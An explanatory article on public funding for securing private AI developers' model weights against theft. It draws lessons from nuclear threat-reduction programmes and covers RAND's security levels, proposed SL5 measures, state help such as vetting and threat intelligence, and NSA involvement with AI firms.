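# Public funding for private AI developers' model-weight security

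## State-owned nuclear material and privately owned model weights

Public funding for model-weight security, or weight-security assistance, is help that a government (the donor) gives a company that trains AI models and controls their files (the developer) to keep the models from being stolen. The help can be money, equipment, staff, intelligence or the use of a secure building. The idea borrows from nuclear policy. Since the early 1990s the United States, later joined by other states, has paid for fences, alarms and storage buildings abroad to protect warheads and bomb material from theft. Those donors dealt mostly with other governments, at sites those governments owned. The most capable AI models belong mainly to competing private companies, and it is not obvious how much of what worked at a Russian naval base would work for them.

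### What a thief gets

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training data well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, encode what the model can do, so anyone who loads a copy of them into the right program has the working model.

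A model's weights contain the result of all the expensive work that went into making it. RAND, an American policy research organisation, singled them out for that reason in a 2024 report. Estimates at the time put the training cost of GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Building an equal model takes computing power, data and methods, but someone who has copied the weights needs only the architecture (the layout into which the numbers fit) and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. Many employees have to know the architecture, it takes up little space, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights anyway.

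Ordinary customers reach a model through the developer's servers, where the company can block requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer loses these controls when a thief runs a stolen copy on other machines, and it cannot get the copy back. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in an inventory and the police may recover it, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place and can make more copies. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

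A model's weights are a huge file (terabytes, for a model of GPT-4's class), so a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block. But the developer cannot lock them in a vault, as an army can with a warhead, because the model earns money only while customers can reach it online. Weights are still easier to guard than the research behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with research ideas, which nobody can isolate as a single digital object and which a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen may reveal. A government that pays to protect weights has a definite object to protect, as the nuclear donors did.

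### The five security levels

How safe model weights are depends on who wants them. RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights, from unpatched software and bribed staff to armed break-in, and used interviews with 32 experts to judge which attackers could carry out each one. From this it built a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level would probably stop.

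| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks with no chosen target |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber powers in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in operations that a top state can run more than 100 times a year |
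| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, so a company at SL2 may still be vulnerable to a disgruntled employee. From SL4 upward, the attacker is usually a state with a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of detailed requirements for the top level, describes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Few companies plan for such an attack. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would likely require help from the national security community, which makes SL5 the obvious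 place for government assistance.

RAND's experts largely agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. Specialists therefore dispute the value of what a donor gets by paying to move a company from SL3 to SL4. The levels also don't specify which models deserve which protection. That depends on how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands, and RAND described the assessment of such risks as a young field.

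### How states paid to secure nuclear material

After a coup failed in Moscow in August 1991, the Soviet Union began to break up with more than 11,000 warheads deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. That November, the US Congress adopted a proposal by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and authorised the Defense Department to spend $400 million on securing, transporting and destroying Soviet weapons. This became the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) covers its history from that emergency to its later work on other continents. The Energy and State Departments ran related programmes. By 2012 Congress had appropriated over $13 billion for CTR and these programmes combined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

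The procedure was roughly the same everywhere. American negotiators first reached an umbrella agreement with the recipient government, because the United States could not spend money in the country without one. The two governments then agreed on the sites. Contractors and officials did the work, and the United States checked that the equipment was in place and in use. At Russian storage sites, the Energy Department started with the quickest ways to delay an intruder: hardened doors and windows, locks, perimeter fences, and movable barriers at the gate. In a second phase, it added central alarms, detection systems and electronic access control tailored to each site. The department identified 105 nuclear sites, with 243 buildings, that needed such help.

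The recipients were Russian state bodies, including the Navy, the Strategic Rocket Forces, the Defence Ministry branch responsible for warheads, and Rosatom, which runs the country's nuclear weapons complex. Cooperation was difficult despite state ownership. For years Russia was reluctant to tell the Americans how many warhead storage sites needed work or to let them in, and US personnel did not get enough access to plan the upgrades until agreements were reached in 2003. The umbrella agreement expired in June 2013, and in late 2014 Russia announced that it would accept no more American help in securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. The Congressional Research Service reported that by then Russia could pay for much of the work itself and seemed unwilling to have US contractors in sensitive military facilities. CTR continued because it had moved on to other countries, and it is still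 a spending category in the Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a smaller scheme with many donors, the Nuclear Security Fund. The fund was set up in 2002, depends on voluntary contributions, and pays for help to member states that ask for it, according to the IAEA's *Resource Mobilization and the Nuclear Security Fund*. Single contributors have given anything from a few thousand euros to more than €11 million, according to the IAEA's *Contributions*, and the agency also accepts goods and services. In 2024 the fund had 38 donors, 16 of them non-governmental, and spent €33 million. Much of the help is training and equipment. That year the IAEA lent 404 pieces of radiation-detection equipment to five states and donated equipment to six. Only 9 percent of the 2024 contributions came without ties to specific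 activities, and donors' conditions left some projects that member states regarded as priorities without funds.

Some nuclear sites are privately owned. In July 2024 an IAEA team of security advisers visited Japan's Mihama power plant, which belongs to Kansai Electric Power, a company with private shareholders. But the agency sends such teams at the request of governments, and the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) states the underlying principle that responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State". So even where a private firm holds the material, a donor can deal with a government that already accepts responsibility for its security. Model weights have no agreed equivalent of this rule.

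### Who holds the weights in late 2026

The most capable models belong mainly to private developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Private here means owned by investors, whether or not the company's shares trade on an exchange. Thiergart and colleagues assume that private developers hold these models when they describe the critical assets SL5 should protect as "held by the frontier AI labs". Their draft came from a non-profit task force that included data-centre operators, chip suppliers, government specialists and security staff from those companies.

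A developer that controls a model's weights often does not own the data centre where the model runs, which may belong to a cloud provider or a firm that rents out secure space and power. The draft's contributors included the head of security at Fluidstack, which supplies computing capacity to AI developers. Some customers run a model on their own premises. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker noted that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still hold weights, though developers will probably confine them to data centres in time. This matters to a donor because a grant to the developer does not by itself improve security at a site that someone else owns.

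Some AI developers are owned or funded by a state. The Technology Innovation Institute, which trained the Falcon models, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, and Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology built a model called Apertus with a national supercomputer. These developers are odd candidates for assistance because they published their weights. RAND observed that there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model once anyone can download it, which also applies to the many models that private companies publish. Weight-security assistance is relevant only to weights that a developer keeps private, and a donor would do well to ask how long the developer plans to keep them private before paying to protect them.

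### What changes when the owner is a company

A private developer has competitors. It has money of its own, it may operate in several countries, and it can refuse.

The Russian Navy and Rosatom did not sell rival products, so a new fence for one did not harm the other. AI developers do compete, and security burdens them beyond the price of the equipment. RAND expected the higher security levels to require sacrifices in productivity and convenience, and Thiergart and colleagues tried to account for competitive pressure and the need for speed in their draft. A government that takes on part of this burden for one company gives that company an advantage over its rivals. Even if the government does not intend this, it will have to answer the charge that it is distorting the market or favouring one company.

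The most important difference between the two cases is the recipient's ability to pay. Russia in the early 1990s had neither the funds nor the political will to secure its arsenal alone, so much of what CTR installed would probably not have been there otherwise. Even then, according to the Congressional Research Service, some opponents in Congress argued that the aid would let Moscow shift its own resources into new weapons. That objection is much stronger against a company that could spend nearly $200 million training a single model and has good commercial reasons to protect it. If the government pays for guards the company would have hired anyway, it subsidizes shareholders without improving security. But the company has less interest in security than the public does, because the victims of a stolen model may be neither its customers nor its investors. The case for public funding depends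 on how much of the protection required by SL5 goes beyond what a prudent business would buy, since no developer will pay for that part alone.

A warhead store is on the territory of the state that owns it, so a donor that has the owner's consent also has the consent of the government that controls the site. An AI developer may have its offices in one country and its weights in another, on machines owned by a company from a third. The government of the country where the company or its data centre is located controls the police, courts and intelligence services that can reach the building. RAND warned that organisations will find weights much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for intelligence operations on their own soil. A foreign donor that is worried about the host government might therefore still need its consent.

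Russia accepted American help securing its nuclear material for two decades before refusing it, but a developer can refuse from the start and may well want to. One reason is inspection. Defense Department contracting rules required recipients of Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) aid to let Americans in to check that the equipment was working and properly used, and a company with trade secrets may dislike such inspections, especially by foreigners. The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to reach that security level within six months of choosing to, which leaves the choice with them. A donor who relies on volunteers may therefore not protect the weights whose theft would do the most damage. Unlike Washington in its dealings with Moscow, a developer's own government can pass a law requiring the company to protect its weights at its own expense.

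## What a government can supply to protect a developer's weights

The most useful help from a state is often in-kind assistance, meaning services, equipment or information instead of cash. A large AI developer can hire guards, buy encryption equipment and employ good security engineers itself, but it can't check a job applicant against an intelligence agency's files or learn from intercepted messages that a foreign spy service has picked it as a target.

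*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society which measures would do most for AI security. They ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance, and partnerships between governments and private developers sixth. Three of the paper's authors, Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI developers' defences, which Lahav and Nevo co-founded and own shares in. A fourth, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper discloses these interests and acknowledges that its advice could enlarge the market for both companies. RAND, where four of the other authors work, had independent reviewers look for signs of bias, but these interests are still a reason to discount the authors'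 enthusiasm for outside tests and audits a little.

### Threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, with what methods and for what purpose. Security companies sell some of it, but Gekker and colleagues point out that the attacks researchers observe and companies disclose are only a fraction of the total, particularly for targets as valuable as model weights. Intelligence agencies know more because they also watch the attackers. A developer can't buy that knowledge because it is secret, and an agency that sold it would risk exposing its sources.

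A state can also collect intrusion reports from companies that would not share them with each other. A developer that discovers an intrusion has little reason to tell its rivals, and a report might reveal trade secrets, create legal liability or raise antitrust questions. If it keeps quiet, the same attack may work at another company. Banks, energy companies and hospitals already pool such reports through information sharing and analysis centers, and Gekker and colleagues propose one for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does part of this work for some leading developers.

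Once an agency has approved a warning for release, it can send the same text to ten developers as easily as to one, so this help need not favour any of them. But to protect its sources, the agency will often remove the details that would have made the warning useful. A developer can read the full version only if it has employees with security clearances.

### Personnel vetting

Ordinary employers check criminal records and previous jobs. Government investigators for a security clearance also look at a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and mental health treatment. They may use a polygraph, and a false answer can have legal consequences beyond the loss of the job. Gekker and colleagues argue that ordinary checks are too weak for AI developers. They cite the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North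 Korean operatives who have obtained American IT jobs under stolen identities.

In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues try to match the government's clearance system as closely as a private employer can. They assign every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long disclosure form for US clearances, and for the two highest levels the company also interviews candidates and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

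Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but the first open question they list is whether it is strong enough. An attacker with the 1,000 experts and $1 billion assumed in SL5 can offer an employee more than any salary, or place a recruit in a junior post and wait. Private investigators can use only the sources lawfully open to private employers, so they cannot check a name against what an intelligence service knows about foreign agents and their contacts. Thiergart and colleagues think developers may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information with the government, or a new law.

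The government could grant full security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive posts. Gekker and colleagues also describe a lighter version, in which the government runs selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. They warn that strict vetting can slow research and deter talented people. The lighter version seems better suited to companies that recruit internationally, although it would not entitle anyone to read classified warnings.

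### Test attacks by state agencies

In a red-team exercise, friendly attackers try to break in and then tell the defenders how they did it. Companies such as Irregular sell this service, but they lack a national cyber agency's unpublished attack tools and its knowledge of how rival states operate, and no agency will sell them these. Gekker and colleagues conclude that state-run tests can be better than commercial ones. Three of them work for a company that sells commercial tests, which gives them a financial interest in the opposite conclusion.

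A government's contribution is particularly hard to replace at SL5. A developer that has met every requirement still doesn't know whether its defences would stop a leading cyber power until an attacker of similar capability has tested them. Such tests would also provide evidence on whether any defence can seriously hinder a top state, a question that divided RAND's experts.

In such a test, the agency risks revealing its tools to a private company, and the developer shows a spy agency where its defences fail. Gekker and colleagues want written rules on the scope of each test, the handling of findings and the repairs afterwards. They also suspect that continuous testing is more valuable than occasional visits, and suggest following the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor site.

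### Shielded and guarded facilities

Thiergart and colleagues describe the kind of site that SL5 would need. Its computers form an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Within it, the weights stay in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility and can run only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed.

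Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how much data can leave per second. A model's answers are small and its weights are very large, so a slow exit lets the answers out but delays a thief for months. For example, if the weights take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) and the exit passes 1 million bits per second, copying them out would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. Under the draft, each developer sets its own limit. The limit slows a theft even if nobody notices it, but it stops working if the weights are not much larger than the output the developer needs to extract. The limit also makes it difficult to train one model at several sites, because someone has to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives.

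The buildings follow parts of Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US government's rules for rooms where people handle its most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues add some requirements of their own.

| Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling without gaps; no windows unless safety codes demand them | Break-ins and observation from outside |
| Soundproofing | Eavesdropping on conversations |
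| Radio shielding and separate conditioning of the power supply | Reading data from stray signals or from fluctuations on the power line |
| Metal enclosures around the computers that hold weights, which cut stray signals by 100 decibels (a factor of 10 billion in power) | The same, from inside the building |
| Entry through a small chamber with interlocking doors | Intruders who follow an employee in |
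| At least two fully vetted people present at all times | A single dishonest employee |
| A response to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material | Intruders who get past the walls |

Gekker and colleagues write that private companies cannot put SL5's physical isolation measures in place on their own. But Thiergart and colleagues wrote their requirements for private companies to carry out, with the company's security chief approving the building and its own vetting replacing government clearances. The construction itself looks well within a rich company's means. The state can add what a company lacks, such as a site on land that the government already protects and counterintelligence officers who look for foreign agents among the staff and suppliers. It can also supply better equipment for encrypting traffic between sites, because the best devices, which the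 NSA certifies as Type 1, are available only to the government and its contractors. A government could also own the whole facility and let developers use it, an option that Gekker and colleagues connect with the US Energy Department's laboratories.

Such a site would have no outside network connections, so it couldn't serve a model to customers over the internet, and Thiergart and colleagues rule out any publicly accessible component. The weights of a model on public sale would have to be kept elsewhere, under weaker protection. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose best model is worth more used inside the company than sold to customers.

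### Secure hardware

A chip has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, and at that moment someone who controls the machine may be able to read them. One remedy is confidential computing, in which the processor works on the data in a sealed-off area that even the machine's operator can't read. Microsoft is already working on this with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, so public money for the same work might add little.

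Current products fall short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of their isolation, and that manufacturers don't include physical attacks on the chip among the threats they defend against. A developer can't fix this by placing a large order, because engineers have to design these protections into a chip years before it goes on sale.

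Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical device, the secure weight module, a sealed unit that would store the weights and do all the computing with them. It would only take in questions and return answers. Without an operating system or general-purpose software, it would offer attackers far fewer ways in. Several parts of it don't exist yet. Researchers would have to work out how to prevent someone from reconstructing the model by asking it many questions, and engineers would have to build a casing that can withstand attack by a state's laboratories. Leading firms estimate that the casing alone would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production.

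The case for public funding seems stronger for this research than for buildings. A developer that paid for the research would bear the whole cost, and its rivals could then buy the same chips. If a government pays and publishes the results, every developer can use them, which also makes it harder to complain of favouritism. For manufacturing, the US Trusted Foundry programme could supply some components from vetted chip makers, but private companies can use it only when they are working under a government contract.

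### Cash and contracts

The largest developers probably need money less than any other government help, since they can raise it elsewhere. Gekker and colleagues nevertheless propose that governments share the cost of security, because much of the benefit goes to the public. Governments could do this through direct funding for shared facilities, tax incentives, or commitments to buy from developers that reach a verified security level.

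A grant doesn't entitle a developer to read classified warnings or buy Type 1 encryptors. A government contract can therefore be worth more to a developer than the money it pays, because it gives access to the Trusted Foundry programme and NSA-certified equipment. Thiergart and colleagues also mention classified contracts as a possible route to better vetting. But a company can't bid for classified work without cleared staff and premises, so an agency has to sponsor its clearance before the company has done any work for the government.

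### How long it would take and what it would cost

Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3, which should stop crime syndicates and insiders, within about one year. They estimate two to three years for SL4, which should stop the standard operations of leading cyber powers, and think private investment would be enough for both levels. They expect SL5 to take at least five years and to require active support from national security agencies. Their chapter on partnerships doesn't break these figures down by task, so the estimates are best read as informed guesses.

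Five years from the paper's publication in July 2026 is the middle of 2031. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, one and a half to three and a half years sooner. Part of the gap exists because the Task Force has set a goal, not a forecast. It plans to start early on whatever takes longest, such as buildings and chips, so that a developer could complete the rest within six months of deciding to. It also began work in March 2025, and five years from then is March 2030. The two groups also overlap. Gekker, Omer Nevo and Vijay Bolina, who co-wrote the July paper, are among those Thiergart and colleagues thank for contributions to the draft.

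The later date seems more realistic. The Task Force's March 2026 draft was preliminary, covered only the slowest items, and left basic questions about vetting and network links open. The chips it calls for were not yet on sale. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, so the models that most need SL5 could exist for years before that protection does. A donor that wants to help during those years would have to support SL4 measures, which developers can pay for themselves.

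Published costs are much harder to find than published dates. Thiergart and colleagues give a figure for the attacker's budget but not for the buildings, vetting or shielded enclosures they require. In their chapter on partnerships, Gekker and colleagues call the cost of advanced security substantial without naming a sum. They also estimate how long a tamper-resistant casing would take to develop, but not its price. Their ranking of measures by "cost-effectiveness" doesn't help with a budget either, because "cost" there means effort in a broad sense, including coordination and difficulty as well as money. A finance ministry could not work out from either document what SL5 would cost for one developer.

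### What Britain and the United States do now

The British government has set up a joint research programme on secure AI infrastructure. Its members are the science and technology ministry, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the National Cyber Security Centre. On 29 January the government published *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information that asked developers, chip makers, cloud companies and universities for ideas by the end of February. The eight research areas include hardware that can prove it is running approved software, controls against unauthorised copying of weights, and monitoring of the fast connections between AI chips. Officials also asked who would buy stronger security and what level of investment the threat justified, so they were still looking for cost figures.

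The call offered no money. The UK government stated that the call was neither a procurement nor a funding competition. It planned to use the answers to choose research priorities and shape technical pilots. The programme also has a commercial aim, among others, which is to help make Britain a trusted place to develop advanced AI. This research could eventually benefit any developer, but it doesn't supply any of them with guards or encryptors.

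American civilian agencies have so far concentrated on guidance. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published a draft on data-centre security, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments until 25 September. NIST wrote it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact for AI developers on testing. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidelines, and looks for threats that those guidelines miss. Its advice is voluntary for private companies and covers only the computing environment, meaning the systems that store data, run the models and control access to them. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to a related initiative, although several of those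 are areas where a developer most needs the state.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes for the US government, said on 8 December 2026 that foreign intelligence services were targeting AI companies' "models, research, and people" and that it was working with the companies to defend them (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency added that its help let American companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". The quoted parts of the statement don't specify what the NSA supplies, to which companies or on what terms, so the help could be anything from occasional warnings to a permanent team on site.

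### The protector's leverage

The NSA issued that statement during a dispute about its other dealings with the same companies. In August a top official had said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA was then taking a key role in a new government programme that tests models with their developers' consent. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that by December the agency was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slowing them down. It compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

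The immediate cause of the dispute was cryptography, the mathematics that keeps banking, messages and state secrets private. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that their models were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story that relies on two unnamed sources, reports that all three companies paused such research at the NSA's request. It also reports that the agency wanted to see any significant code-breaking results first, and was considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei was less sure that every company had paused.

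The NSA denied that it was slowing down technology. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), another Reuters story, treats the 8 December statement as an apparent response to these reports. But DiMolfetta noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

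None of these reports shows the NSA making its protection conditional on access or obedience, but the agency still gains leverage because the tools it uses to protect developers can also be used to control them. A clearance lets a developer's staff read classified warnings, and under the reported rules it would also determine who may work on a branch of mathematics. According to Geo News, companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or keep them out of key research, and some cryptographers from other countries could lose access to their own work. A developer that finds the terms too strict can't easily go elsewhere, since VandeHei judges that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to red-team the top models.

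OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies conduct research into code-breaking and who sees the results. But the security researcher Christopher Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies will do the same research. One of Reuters' sources complained that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months.

Weak security at the companies is part of the reason for the pressure. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the cryptography work, VandeHei reported, and the companies are responsible for their own protection. A developer with better defences might therefore have a stronger case for being left alone, which gives it a non-financial reason to accept help. But the help would come from the NSA, which has its own use for the results. Whereas the Americans who paid for fences around Russian warheads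 wanted the warheads to stay where they were, the NSA breaks codes, and an AI model that finds weaknesses in encryption is valuable to it.

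## What happened when earlier programmes paid private owners

Since the Cold War, the United States has run at least three programmes that spent public money on dangerous technology or material held by businesses and hospitals. In the 1990s the Defense Department financed new companies at former Soviet arms factories. Since 2008 the Energy Department has fitted American hospitals with alarms and cameras to protect radioactive material, and since 2014 it has also paid hospitals to give up some of it. The factory programme largely failed. The hospital programmes did better, mainly because the government knew what it was buying and could check that it had received it.

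### Joint ventures in Soviet arms factories

The Soviet Union left behind 2,000 to 4,000 arms factories, laboratories and institutes, which had employed 9 to 14 million people. Many of the workers now had little to do and often went unpaid. The Clinton administration worried that Russia would reopen idle plants to rearm itself or to sell advanced weapons abroad, so the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) programme began helping arms enterprises switch to civilian products. Congress authorised this work, known as defence conversion, in 1992 and prohibited it in 1996. *Reevaluating U.S. Defense Conversion Assistance to Russia* (Bergstrom, 2013) calls the effort short-lived and troubled.

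GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how American officials listed 150 enterprises in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan that had worked on weapons of mass destruction or on the missiles, ships and aircraft that carry them. The Defense Department then hired American companies to form joint ventures with enterprises on the list. A venture typically combined American public and private money with the enterprise's buildings and workers. Officials hoped the venture would make a profit and that the parent enterprise would then invest in it instead of in weapons. Some of the enterprises were still state bodies, but the ventures were commercial and needed customers to succeed.

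By March 1997 the Department had paid out $143 million. GAO reviewed 24 projects, most of them two or three years old.

| State of the project in early 1997 | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| No longer operating | 5 |
| Not yet in production, with major obstacles | 4 |
| Not yet in production, no apparent obstacles | 4 |
| In production, with major obstacles | 3 |
| In production and moving forward | 4 |
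| Housing for missile troops | 4 |

The housing projects existed because the host countries would not disband missile units until the troops had somewhere to live.

The best result came from a factory in Kazakhstan that stopped making submarine-launched missiles, switched to containers for very cold liquids and sold them in Europe. A venture by Belomo, a Belarusian maker of satellite optics that had once employed 40,000 people, did less well. The venture had a $960,000 contract, employed 88 former defence workers and made 19,023 laser pointers, or about $50 of public money per pointer. It closed in 1996, when prices fell and Asian suppliers undercut it. In Russia, a plan to bottle soft drinks at a cruise missile enterprise collapsed because the partners could not agree, after using only $195,000 of a $5.1 million contract.

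GAO could not confirm that any of the projects had directly reduced the capacity to make weapons. A typical venture occupied one building, often abandoned, in an enormous complex. Nobody knew how much the complex had been able to produce beforehand, or whether its owner was modernising a production line somewhere else. Instead, GAO counted projects with ties to weapons of mass destruction. At least 11 used buildings that had once served such weapons, and at least eight employed people who had worked on them, but only one converted resources that were still making them. The projects may have had some effect that GAO couldn't measure, but the Department had no way of checking whether it had met the goal it had chosen.

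Recipients also misunderstood who would get the money. According to the American partners, Belarusian officials had expected their government to receive it, and did not realise help would come through private American firms as equipment and business advice. All three business ventures in Belarus failed or went dormant, and the partners blamed both this confusion and the political and economic climate. Ukrainian companies had expected the Defense Department to pay them directly, rather than pay the joint venture or the American partner.

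### The Defense Enterprise Fund

Congress also authorised a private non-profit, the Defense Enterprise Fund, to continue the conversion work. The fund began in June 1994 with a $7.7 million government grant. It was supposed to invest in businesses at arms enterprises, attract private capital and support itself by 1998. The Defense Department first proposed to give it $118 million and later settled on $71 million.

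By December 1996 the Defense Enterprise Fund had invested $16.6 million and spent $6.8 million on running costs, or 41 cents for every dollar invested. GAO judged these costs to be in line with those of similar American funds in the region, because it compared them with the whole grant each fund was due to receive rather than with the amount invested.

GAO's main complaint was about oversight. The grant agreement required benchmarks for progress in demilitarisation, but the fund had set none, although it tracked investment measures such as its rate of return. The Pentagon agency in charge had held only two of the six-monthly progress reviews the agreement called for, and had not documented the results systematically. Fund officials counted one Russian project as a success because it had reached production and the American partner had bought out the Russian one. That may have been a good outcome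 for an investor, but it gave little indication of whether the project had advanced demilitarisation.

Two later audits by the Pentagon's inspector general, summarised in the National Academies' *DOD Inspector General Audits*, found that these problems had continued. In August 2000 the auditors concluded that the CTR office still could not evaluate the fund effectively and had missed its objectives for self-sufficiency. They recommended a plan for selling or liquidating the fund. In December 2001 they identified at least $2.2 million in management costs that a grants officer could have rejected if the law had allowed the Pentagon to write the usual federal cost rules into the grant.

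The Moscow Times' *DEF Guide to Waste Management*, an opinion column by the paper's former editor Matt Bivens, gives a harsher account. Citing a Pentagon audit, Bivens wrote that the fund had spent at least $35.6 million on managing $66.7 million, or 53 cents for each dollar. The fund had bought a $3 million stake in a St Petersburg computer maker and then lent the company another $3 million, although auditors thought the whole business might be worth $1 million. When Bivens and a former employee of the fund asked for evidence that it had created 3,375 jobs for defence workers, the Pentagon reduced the claim to 1,250. Bivens was campaigning against the fund and his choice of examples is not neutral, but the official audits also found that nobody could properly evaluate the fund.

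Enterprise funds can succeed. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran ten in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and reports that the proceeds in some cases significantly exceeded the original grant. But those funds aimed to develop private business, so a profitable investment also met the fund's goal. The Defense Enterprise Fund had to both earn a return and demilitarise an industry, but it measured only the return.

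### The dispute over freed Russian money

Congress had begun to lose patience with conversion before GAO published its review. It refused the fund more CTR money for 1996, banned spending CTR money on conversion the following year, and made the ban permanent in the defence act for 2000. Some members thought the programme simply subsidised Russia's arms industry. Others wanted to spend the money on conversion projects at home.

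Critics also objected to CTR as a whole, arguing that it freed Russian money for other uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* covers the House debate over the 1997 budget, in which Representative Gerald Solomon argued that "if we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money". He complained that the United States was paying Russia to dismantle old missiles while Russia was building new ones. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, claimed that CTR had eased the Russian military's budget problems and freed resources for modernisation and the war in Chechnya, but also argued that the programme had so far done very little. These criticisms are hard to reconcile, because aid that has barely arrived cannot have freed much money. In its first three years, CTR spent only about a tenth of the $1.2 billion that Congress had appropriated.

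Supporters replied that Russia received equipment and expertise, not cash that it could divert. This only partly answers Solomon, because a free service also saves money if the recipient would otherwise have paid for it. Their stronger reply was that without American help, Russia would have neglected to eliminate its old weapons safely and modernised its forces anyway.

American aid for eliminating nuclear weapons probably changed much more in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan than in Russia. Russia had eliminated many of the weapons covered by the START I arms treaty before much of the aid arrived. The Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia could probably have complied with the treaty alone, but argued that aid made the process faster and safer. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had hesitated to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory, partly because of the cost, and went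 ahead after the United States promised to help pay.

Congress tried to address the objection by attaching conditions. Under the law as reproduced in Justia's *2004 US Code* (2004), a recipient was expected to invest its own resources in destroying weapons that it was bound by treaty to destroy. It also had to forgo any military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs. According to the Congressional Research Service, money for 2003 went unspent until Congress gave the president authority to waive the required certifications. One drawback of strict conditions is that if the recipient doesn't meet them, the donor has to stop work that it wants done for its own safety.

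Providing equipment instead of cash did not guarantee a useful result either. The United States spent $95.5 million on plants to convert Russian missile fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel in its commercial space programme, according to the DOD Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002).

### Alarms and cameras for hospitals

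Hospitals use strong radioactive sources to treat cancer and to irradiate donated blood so that its white cells don't attack the patient. Someone who stole such a source could combine it with ordinary explosives to make a dirty bomb. The bomb would probably kill few people, but it could spread panic and close part of a city for a long time. Others, rather than the hospital, would bear most of that damage.

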